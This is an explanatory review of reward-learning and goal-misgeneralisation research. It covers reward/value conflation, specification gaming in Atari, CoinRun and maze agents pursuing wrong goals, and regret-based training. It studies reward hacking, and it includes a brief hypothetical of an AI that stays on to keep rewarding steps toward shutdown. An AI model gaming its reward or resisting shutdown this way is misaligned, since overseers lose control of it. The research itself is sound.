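In the five-square corridor, the agent can step from square 3 forward to square 4 or back to square 2. Neither step earns a reward, but square 4 has a value of 10 and square 2 a value of 8.1. If the person chooses by these values, the difference of 1.9 leads them to pick the forward step 87 percent of the time. A reward model built on the assumption that only rewards matter will then assign square 4 a reward 1.9 points higher than square 2's.

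Marklund and colleagues prove a general result for comparisons of single moves that start from the same state: if the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward of each state is its value plus a constant. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited number. The researchers expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, but they don't prove this.

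This is the same *conflation* that designers often cause when they shape rewards by hand. Formally, a proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number $c$, some number $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At 1, the proxy consists of value alone. (Value here is undiscounted, and counts how far each later reward lies above or below the best average the agent could achieve.)

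### How little conflation is enough

Their three-state example shows how much harm a small $\beta$ can do. The rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and $M$ in the terminal state. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.

Let $M$ be 20 and $\varepsilon$ be 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends 15 steps on average in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. Now pay it $p$ points instead of −1 in the instrumental state and leave the other rewards as they are. Moving on earns $(p+20)/17$ per step and staying earns $p$, so staying is better once $p$ exceeds 1.25. For any $\varepsilon$, the threshold is

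$$p > \frac{20\,\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 1/100, a reward of 0.2 is enough, which is one hundredth of the reward for reaching the terminal state. The agent then receives a true reward of −1 per step forever.

These thresholds assume that a designer has changed only one number. If the proxy is a mixture of reward and value, the damage depends on $\beta$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1/15, the terminal state is worth 18.9 points more than the common state, and the instrumental state 16.8 points more. Because the instrumental state is almost as valuable as the terminal state, even a small share of value in the proxy makes the instrumental state worth pursuing as an end.

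| | $\varepsilon$ = 1/15 | $\varepsilon$ = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait in the common state | 15 steps | 100 steps |
| True reward per step if the agent keeps moving | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Payment for the means above which the agent stays there | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Degree of conflation above which the agent stays there | 13 percent | 6 percent |
| True reward per step if the agent stays | −1 | −1 |

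The main theorem says that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, traps the agent in this example if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. Both parts of that condition matter. With $M$ at 20, a degree below 5 percent would do no harm however long the wait, because the proxy would still pay less in the instrumental state than in the common one. (An earlier illustration by Marklund and colleagues, a payment of $M/20$, works only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/19.)

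A reward learned from comparisons of single moves is far worse, because it consists entirely of value. With $\varepsilon$ at 1/15, the agent would earn 16.8 per step by staying at the means and only 2.1 by moving on. A further theorem shows that such a reward traps the agent whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, about 1.08 here.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in larger environments where the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to revisit, although they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. They give two hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist an urge for a minute, then for longer. If its learned reward function gives reward for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist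 gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never curing anyone. In the second, people want an AI system to shut down, and its learned reward function gives reward for steps towards shutting down, so the system can get more reward by staying on and continuing to take such steps. Nobody has observed either case, and a provider would probably notice the therapist's behaviour and correct it. But Marklund and colleagues point out that the agent might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own correction.

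### Does this explain the agent on the ladder?

Marklund and colleagues present the agent on the top rung as an instance of conflation. The ladder leads to the key, so the top rung has a high value, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. The behaviour fits this explanation, but the cause is less certain because the frozen reward model probably hadn't learned from people. Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the best of several runs, and they did multiple runs only with the program as annotator. The program compared points already earned, without counting any that the key might bring later.

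Another explanation is that the reward model got the timing wrong. Its prediction depends only on the total reward over a clip, so if a clip shows the agent jumping for the key and then taking it, the model can put the reward on the jump and still correctly predict which clip was preferred. Ibarz and colleagues say that their models matched the true score less closely over short intervals, and that agents could exploit badly timed rewards. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, includes all three games. According to the list, the model in Montezuma's Revenge "rewards too early an action that seems to lead to grabbing the key", the agent in Hero repeatedly missed a spider by a narrow margin, and the agent in Private Eye did things that looked like the start of an arrest. Marklund and colleagues agree that rewarding a near miss in Private Eye is a different fault from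 conflation.

Part of the paper's explanation might still hold because of the automatic comparisons. These favoured the expert's clips whether or not the expert was scoring in them, so a model trained on them could have learned to reward places on the way to the key. The paper doesn't make clear whether the frozen models were trained on such comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues also seem to get one detail wrong when they write that the agent can never return to the goal because the game ends when it completes the level. Montezuma's Revenge continues with another level, and Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, so play continued as one long episode. An agent could therefore collect the key again in the next game. This doesn't undo the argument, which only needs the key to be much harder to revisit than the top rung.

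The runs with contractors are better evidence for the theory. In Pong, hitting the ball is a means of scoring, but people rewarded it for its own sake, and the agent learned to get easy hits even when that meant a worse score. Marklund and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that people who train an agent often give feedback on how good an action is, not on the reward it brings. If the agent treats that feedback as reward, it can end up staying in states that bring no real reward. The same habit can also be useful. Ibarz and colleagues think the contractors did better than the program in Beamrider because they were unintentionally shaping the reward.

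### Judging the move instead of the position

Whether such feedback does harm depends on what people are judging. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that they judge the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, and one clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal while another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the usual reward model predicts that people will choose each equally often. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent heads for the goal. Knox and colleagues measure the difference by *regret*, which is how much less return the agent's choices lead to than the best choices would. The regret is 0 for the good clip and 4 for the bad one, because each wrong step loses one point and undoing it loses another. In earlier work, the same group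 had found that regret predicted people's choices better than reward did.

If people choose this way, a standard reward model learns an approximation of the *advantage* of each action, which is the return from taking the action minus the return from taking the best one:

$$A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$$

The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards therefore gains nothing by waiting on the ladder. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon$ at 1/15, staying at the means would lose 2.12 points per step, while moving on would lose nothing. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and note that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the true values as potentials.

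The two accounts of human choice are closer than these results suggest. If two clips of equal length start in the same state and the outcome of every move is certain, the value of the starting state cancels out, and both accounts predict the same choices. The difference is in the form of the reward model. Marklund and colleagues' model assigns a reward to each state, so it can reward moving on only by rewarding the next state, and the agent can then keep collecting that reward by staying there. A model that assigns a reward to each action can reward moving on without rewarding staying. The Atari reward model took only images as input, because adding the agent's actions hadn't improved its performance in Ibarz and colleagues' tests.

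Learned advantages are never exact, however, and small errors can bring the loops back. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change how clips of equal length compare, so such comparisons can't reveal this error. Suppose the agent loses a point for each step in the corridor, so that a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back −2. If the learned advantages are all 1.1 too high, a step forward followed by a step back earns 0.2, and an agent that doesn't discount will repeat this forever instead of reaching the flag.

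Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds, using computer-generated preferences based on regret. They compared agents that accumulated the learned advantages as if they were rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two did equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the theory correctly predicted which would do better, based on whether the best loop's total was positive or negative. A positive loop kept the agent from finishing, which was bad if the task had an end and good if it was better to continue.

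Marklund and colleagues say this work shows that agents do poorly when the learned advantages are only approximate. But Knox and colleagues themselves conclude that the mistake does surprisingly little harm if the designer deals with the arbitrary constant. They recommend including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step earns 0. This moved the highest learned number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Agents even learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward. But the preferences in these experiments were constructed to follow the regret formula, so the results don't show how well the method would work with choices like those of the Atari contractors.

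Acting directly on the learned numbers, instead of adding them up over future steps, avoids loops. Even in Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent that had learned pure value and looked only one step ahead would compare 16.8 for staying at the means with 18.9 for moving on, and would move on. Knox and colleagues argue that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT had already been doing something like this unintentionally, because they learned a reward from comparisons of replies and then trained the model as though each reply were a separate task. The drawback is that an agent trained this way can't improve by learning from the long-term results of its actions.

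The other solution is to correct the reward model's assumption about people. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that a learner that knows people choose by bootstrapped return can work out their goals even if their beliefs about the future are mistaken. The later paper cautions that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 1/100$, a learner that removed 93 percent of the value from its reward would still leave the agent stuck at the means.

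## CoinRun and the maze: correct rewards, wrong goals

The agent on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge learned from an incorrect reward model. Langosco and colleagues instead studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained agents on Procgen, a collection of video games in which a program generates the levels. An agent trained on 100,000 different levels has to learn skills that also work in new levels, because it can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

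### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must jump over obstacles and dodge enemies to reach a coin. Taking the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else adds or subtracts points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents received the screen as an image, trained for 200 million steps with the PPO algorithm, and learned to reach the coin reliably.

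Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. It kept its skills, unlike an agent in another of their examples, which stopped playing competently when they altered the contrast of the picture.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the real coin less often, which means the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward, so their agent probably collected its coins by accident.

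A small change to the training levels largely prevented the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the levels, the agents pursued it far more often in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, including the first four fifths, where it had never encountered one during training.

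### Cheese, lines and gems

In another Procgen game, the agent is a mouse in a maze and has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the top right corner throughout training. When they put it somewhere else, the mouse went to the top right corner.

This failure took more varied training to fix. The researchers trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, varying the region's size between agents. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large. Those that did had partly learned to go to the corner, even though doing so had failed many times in training.

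A further experiment removed location as a cue. The agent trained in mazes where it earned the reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. In the test, each maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

It's debatable whether this agent made a mistake. A designer who wanted lines would call its choice goal misgeneralisation, while a designer who wanted yellow objects would be satisfied. Both would have given the same rewards in training.

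### Keys that open nothing

In the coin and cheese experiments, the agents learned to go to the place where the reward used to be. In Keys and Chests, agents learned to pursue keys, which had only been a means to the reward. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses one up each time it opens a chest, and only opening chests earns reward.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an agent that gathered all of them and visited chests along the way did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

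Collecting spare keys delays the remaining chests. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 100-step detour reduces a chest's value by about 10 percent, and an agent that never returns to the chest gets no reward for it. Marklund and colleagues had warned about rewards that mix means with ends. Here the agent was rewarded only for the end, opening chests, but it still came to pursue the means, collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent found them more often than it opened chests.

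Shah and colleagues built a similar example in a game with apples, monsters and shields. Eating an apple earned 1 point and colliding with a monster lost 1. A shield earned nothing, but if a monster hit an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappeared. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it ate fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200.

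### Goals that training can't tell apart

All these failures have the same cause as the corridor agent's walk away from the relocated flag. Two goals required the same actions in training, so pursuing either earned the same reward. Which goal an agent learns depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour goals that depend on simpler features, or that the agent achieves more often.

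This also explains why Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent kept following a misleading guide while its reward fell. In training, the guide was always right but vanished at random partway through a game, so the agent learned to follow it and then remember the route. Because following the guide never lost points, "follow the guide" and "follow the guide unless it is losing you points" led to the same actions. The agent had the information it needed to overrule a guide, but training had never required it to do so.

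Shah and colleagues found this failure, which they hadn't designed, in an agent that other researchers had built to learn from companions. Those researchers suggested training with a wider range of companions, so that the agent would learn which ones to follow.

Sometimes the agent's own progress creates the new situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned more reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until further training taught it to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and no amount of further training could help.

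### How rare is too rare?

The 2 percent result raises the question of how many training levels must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. In that paper, a level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal there falls more than some amount $C$ short of the best possible return for the right goal. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one.

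Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after training, when the agent is in use. All the other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns run from 0 to 1. Real training seldom finds the best policy, so suppose that it stops at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

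then at least one policy that training could stop at pursues the wrong goal perfectly when in use, and falls short of the best return for the right goal by more than $\beta C$.

A policy that is best for the wrong goal in every level loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can't reject the policy.

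Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point, missing it earns 0, and there is no discounting. Training stops at any policy that averages at least 0.99, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The cheese is in the corner in 995 of every 1,000 training mazes and elsewhere in the other 5. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never comes across the cheese on the way, averages 0.995, which is high enough for training to stop. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 percent of the mazes the mouse faces after training, its average falls to 0.1.

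Making such mazes more common helps gradually. A policy that fails in a fraction $f$ of them loses $\alpha f$ on average, so training accepts it if $f$ is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$.

| Training mazes with the cheese away from the corner | Average return of the mouse that always goes to the corner | Largest share of those mazes that an accepted policy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.995 | All |
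| 1 percent | 0.99 | All |
| 2 percent | 0.98 | Half |
| 10 percent | 0.90 | A tenth |

At 2 percent, the tolerance of 0.01 rules out a mouse that always ignores the cheese but not one that ignores it half the time.

The theorem shows only that training *could* end with the wrong goal. It doesn't estimate how likely that is, because it leaves out inductive biases. An algorithm that favoured cheese over corners might learn the right goal without training on any maze that separates the two. CoinRun agents did much better with the coin placed randomly in 2 percent of training levels than the theorem alone would suggest.

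### An adversary that chooses the levels

A designer could add more distinguishing levels, but would first have to know which wrong goal the agent might learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require this. They train the agent against an adversary, a program that selects levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible return. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, the regret is

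$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. Its average regret over the original training mazes was 0.005. An adversary that can choose any maze will pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. This raises the average to 1, and the mouse then has to learn to find the cheese. The adversary only needs to find mazes where the mouse could have done better, which requires no information about corners.

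The adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing returns, because the lowest returns may come from mazes that no policy can solve. Regret is 0 in such a maze, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

If training brings the agent's regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible on the adversary's worst selection of levels, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every other selection from the same set. In the example, it would average at least 0.99 wherever the cheese was. This guarantee holds only if the designer can produce the distinguishing levels, at least in a simulator, and the reward is correct in them, though a designer is least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations.

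Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, but the dish could appear without it. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. Distinguishing levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels, with extra runs at zero and 100 percent.

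Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, failed in the corner game and in Keys and Chests unless about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing, but about 1 percent was enough in the dish game. Together with the CoinRun result, this suggests that no single percentage is safe for every task.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. One stores levels where the agent's regret was high and has the agent practise on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small random edits to the stored ones. In the corner game, every version of regret-based training worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of what ordinary training needed, and some worked with fewer. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, which they could calculate because the mazes were simple, it prevented the failure in all three games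 even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Outside such simple games, nobody can calculate the best possible return. The researchers' more realistic version estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in each level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that spends its time on keys opens one chest at most. Its best return and its current average are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened all three chests. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the same agent's best return is 3 and its current average is 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary therefore selects the level with many chests, which doesn't expose the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that ACCEL's extra freedom to produce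 levels made this worse, because it let the adversary act on its bad estimates more.

An adversary can't select levels it never encounters. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the first examples had to come from the training levels. With edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented the failure even without any distinguishing levels to begin with.

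Shah and colleagues discuss an alternative for situations that a designer can't simulate. The designer could keep several policies that all do well in training, and have the agent ask a person when the policies disagree. If one policy goes to the corner and another goes to the cheese, the agent would ask the first time the cheese was not in the corner. But a large collection of policies will disagree about almost everything unfamiliar, so the agent may ask too often to be useful.

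### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

None of this predicts which of the possible goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict it from the agent's training history. Their agents looked for coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents each trained on a single object, such as a red cross. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more. They tested all 108 in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 games per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had encountered in training.

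The agents' preferences between such objects were mostly consistent, though nothing in training had required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network trained with PPO, and their agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. How large or distinctive the objects look on the screen may matter too.

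The agents' preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and their preference for the new feature was weaker than it would otherwise have been.

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, gives each colour and shape a value. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on the object raises them until the sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose that all the values start at 0, the target is 4, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the object already has a value of 2 from "cross", so "black" and "cross" gain only 1 each.

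| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row reproduces the experiments' findings. "Red" keeps its value although the second stage never rewarded it, "cross" ends up higher than after training on the black cross alone, and "black" ends up lower. In this simplified version, the agent would prefer a red cross, worth 5, to the black cross it trained on most recently.

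The full method lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than several simpler versions. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two.

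A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than what the agent trained on. The researchers tested only one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent once. Their method also needs a list of features that might matter. Such a list is easy to write for coloured shapes, but for CoinRun someone would have had to think of "the right-hand end of the level" before the method could make predictions about it.

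### Do these agents have goals?

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether anything inside it corresponds to a goal. Langosco and colleagues looked for evidence of such a goal in their CoinRun agent, whose network had two outputs. The *actor* chose the actions, and the *critic* estimated the value of the current state. The training algorithm used the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

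The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed them would have stopped there. But the agent ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. Neither the critic nor the actor had learned to value the coin. It's hard to say whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall, as the critic's estimates suggest, or to move right, as the actor did.

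In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people shouldn't expect agents to pursue reward. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. This doesn't give the agent a desire for reward, any more than training in a blue room would give it a liking for blue walls.

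In reply to the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about other things.

The CoinRun agent fits this account well, since moving right had always accompanied the reward. The agent with the misleading guide comes closer to a direct test, because it could observe its reward falling and didn't change its behavior. But it had never had to respond to such a fall while following a guide, so it may not have known how. Turner's main claim is about much more intelligent agents, so these experiments can't settle it.

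He later limited the essay to one family of learning algorithms, which includes PPO. Other designs do pursue reward directly. A comment on the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* gives the example of programs like AlphaGo, which played the board game Go by searching possible moves for those with the best expected result. If such a program had a correct model of CoinRun and its reward, it would find the coin wherever it was.

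Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and ask what behaviour each reward will strengthen. This advice is useful for CoinRun, where a correct reward strengthened the wrong behaviour. But faulty rewards can still do harm. The points strengthened the boat's circling in the lagoon, even though points may never have been its goal.

A more deflationary reading is that these agents learned shortcuts, like the ones that make agents fail in slightly altered versions of Pong. Shah and colleagues themselves count an image classifier as a case of goal misgeneralisation because it was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Saying that the classifier's goal was to detect rulers adds nothing to saying that it relied on them. Similarly, attributing a goal to the CoinRun agent adds nothing to saying that it learned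 to move right and avoid obstacles, which describes everything it did, including running through the wall.

The mouse is harder to describe this way. The path to the top right corner of a maze often leads left or down for a while, so a mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends. The mouse reached the corner in mazes it had never encountered, and knowing that it heads for the corner is enough to predict where it will end up. Its behavior is more than a habit of pressing certain buttons, though it doesn't require the mouse to want anything.

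## Atari games with small changes: skills that do not transfer

The mouse that ran to the wrong corner could still get through mazes, but in many Atari games a small change makes the agent lose the skill itself. An early example is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In a 2017 paper on a method called schema networks, Kansky and colleagues reported that a trained agent played badly after they moved the paddle up the screen or put a wall in front of the bricks. Those changes did alter the game a little, since a raised paddle leaves the player less time to react, but later researchers changed only the picture.

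### Breakout with a rectangle in the background

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on ordinary Breakout with the A3C algorithm until it scored over 400 points. They then made four variants in which the ball, paddle and bricks behaved exactly as before. One had a brick-sized rectangle added to the background, another had a square that changed position every 1,000 steps, and the other two had green lines or diagonals drawn behind the game. The trained agent never scored more than 3 points in any variant.

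The usual remedy is *fine-tuning*, continuing to train the old network on the new task. Gamrian and Goldberg tried several versions, keeping some layers of the network fixed, retraining others and resetting others to random values. At best, a fine-tuned network took as long to learn a variant as one trained from scratch. In the variant with the rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably scored more than 300 points, while fine-tuned networks struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

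The agent had not necessarily forgotten how to play. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a separate network to redraw each frame of the new game as a frame of the old one, then gave the redrawn frames to the original agent without training it further.

| Breakout variant | Score on the new picture | Score on the redrawn picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
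| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The agent in this comparison had scored 302 on the original game, so redrawing the picture restored all or nearly all of its performance. The network could still move the paddle to the ball, but only when the pictures resembled those in training. Redrawing worked even though the new frames were flawed and sometimes lacked bricks or the ball.

One drawback of the method is that each variant needed its own translator, trained for 260,000 to 384,000 iterations on images from both games. Gamrian and Goldberg also chose the best translator by letting the agent play with each one and comparing scores, so they used the new game's reward, though not to train the agent. In the driving game Road Fighter, where later levels have different backgrounds and road widths, translation produced only an adequate driver. They improved on this by having a new agent imitate five recorded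 games and then practise on its own.

### Variants that Atari made for people

Other researchers have had better results with fine-tuning. Farebrother and colleagues argued in 2018 that agents can transfer between versions of an Atari game if the designer uses regularisation, techniques that make a network less likely to fit the details of its training data. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues tested transfer more widely in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022). They used the variants built into the original cartridges, which had switches that made the games progressively harder for human players. Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway have 72 versions between them. In Space Invaders, the player can face faster bombs, moving shields or invisible aliens, in any combination.

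Rusu and colleagues trained an agent on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps and compared it with agents trained for just as long on each variant. Without further training, the first agent usually did worse on the variants than the agents trained on them, but often far better than an untrained agent. After 10 million steps of fine-tuning on a variant, it did better in most cases than both the agent without fine-tuning and a new agent trained on that variant for 10 million steps.

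The agent trained on basic Breakout did better on the "timed" variants than agents trained on those variants. In these versions, the ball and paddle move as usual, but a clock replaces the score on the screen. The agent played well even though it had never seen the clock, whereas a plain rectangle had ruined the performance of Gamrian and Goldberg's agent.

One likely reason is that the score changes all the time in ordinary Breakout, so training teaches a network to ignore the digits. The background never changes during training, so the network doesn't learn to ignore it. The training methods also differed. Rusu and colleagues used Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN, and made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to succeed with a memorised sequence of moves. They also reported the best three agents from a search over training settings, so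 a typical run would probably transfer less well.

So fine-tuning does not always fail. Most of Atari's variants make the game harder, and people also do worse when the bombs fall faster, so an agent that scores lower on them may still have transferred its skill quite well. An easier variant is a clearer test of rigidity.

### HackAtari: easier games and lower scores

Researchers usually run Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that simulates the console and runs the original game programs. *HackAtari* (2024) added a way to change a game by altering values in the simulated console's memory while the game runs. For instance, a program can stop enemies from appearing by overwriting the values that represent them. The first collection had 50 variations on 16 games.

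In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used the method to simplify games. They took agents trained on the original games and measured their *zero-shot transfer*, which is performance on a changed task without further training. IMPALA, one of the stronger learning algorithms in the comparison, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. Other algorithms and network designs also showed large drops. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues report that agents failed to cross a road with no moving cars.

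The human players in the study, by contrast, improved on most of the simplified games. The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, but the paper elsewhere gives the number of participants as 134. It also gives the number of game variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and its detailed list has 32, across 17 games. No later version has corrected these figures. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion, but the paper is a preprint presented at workshops, and its exact numbers may be unreliable.

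Over the wider set of games, IMPALA's average stayed above the human level even after the changes. This is compatible with losing more than half its performance on most games, because agents are far enough ahead of people in some games to stay ahead after a large loss. Suppose an agent scores 8, 4, 2 and 2 times as much as people in four games, for an average of 4 times the human score. If it loses 60 percent of its score in every game, its average is still 1.6 times the human score, even though it now scores below people in two of the four.

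An average like this also depends on which human scores it uses. If people score twice as high on the simplified games as on the originals, an agent that scores 1.6 times the human score on the originals still scores lower than people playing the simplified games. Comparing each player's own scores before and after the change is a more useful way to assess rigidity.

### How a Pong agent can win without following the ball

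The clearest explanation for such a drop comes from Pong, a video game version of table tennis with one paddle on each side of the screen. The computer's paddle follows the ball vertically, so an agent can use that paddle's height as a shortcut for judging roughly where the ball is. When Delfosse and colleagues changed how the opponent moved, for example by freezing its paddle, the agent could no longer hit the ball, even though a frozen opponent is easy to beat because it returns only balls that come straight at it.

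A small calculation with invented numbers shows why training doesn't prevent this. Let $b$ be the height of the ball when it reaches the agent's side and $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle. Suppose the agent moves its own paddle to

$$h = w\,b + (1-w)\,e$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to the ball. At $w=1$ it uses only the ball, and at $w=0$ it uses only the opponent's paddle. It misses the ball's height by

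$$h - b = (1-w)(e-b)$$

Suppose heights on the court run from −80 to 80, the agent's paddle reaches 8 units above and below its centre, and the opponent trails the ball by at most 3 units. In training, an agent that follows only the opponent's paddle is never more than 3 units from the ball, so it catches every ball. Suppose the opponent is then frozen at height 0 and balls arrive at all heights equally often.

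| Weight on the ball, $w$ | Largest error in training | Balls caught in training | Balls caught with the opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 20% |
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 10% |

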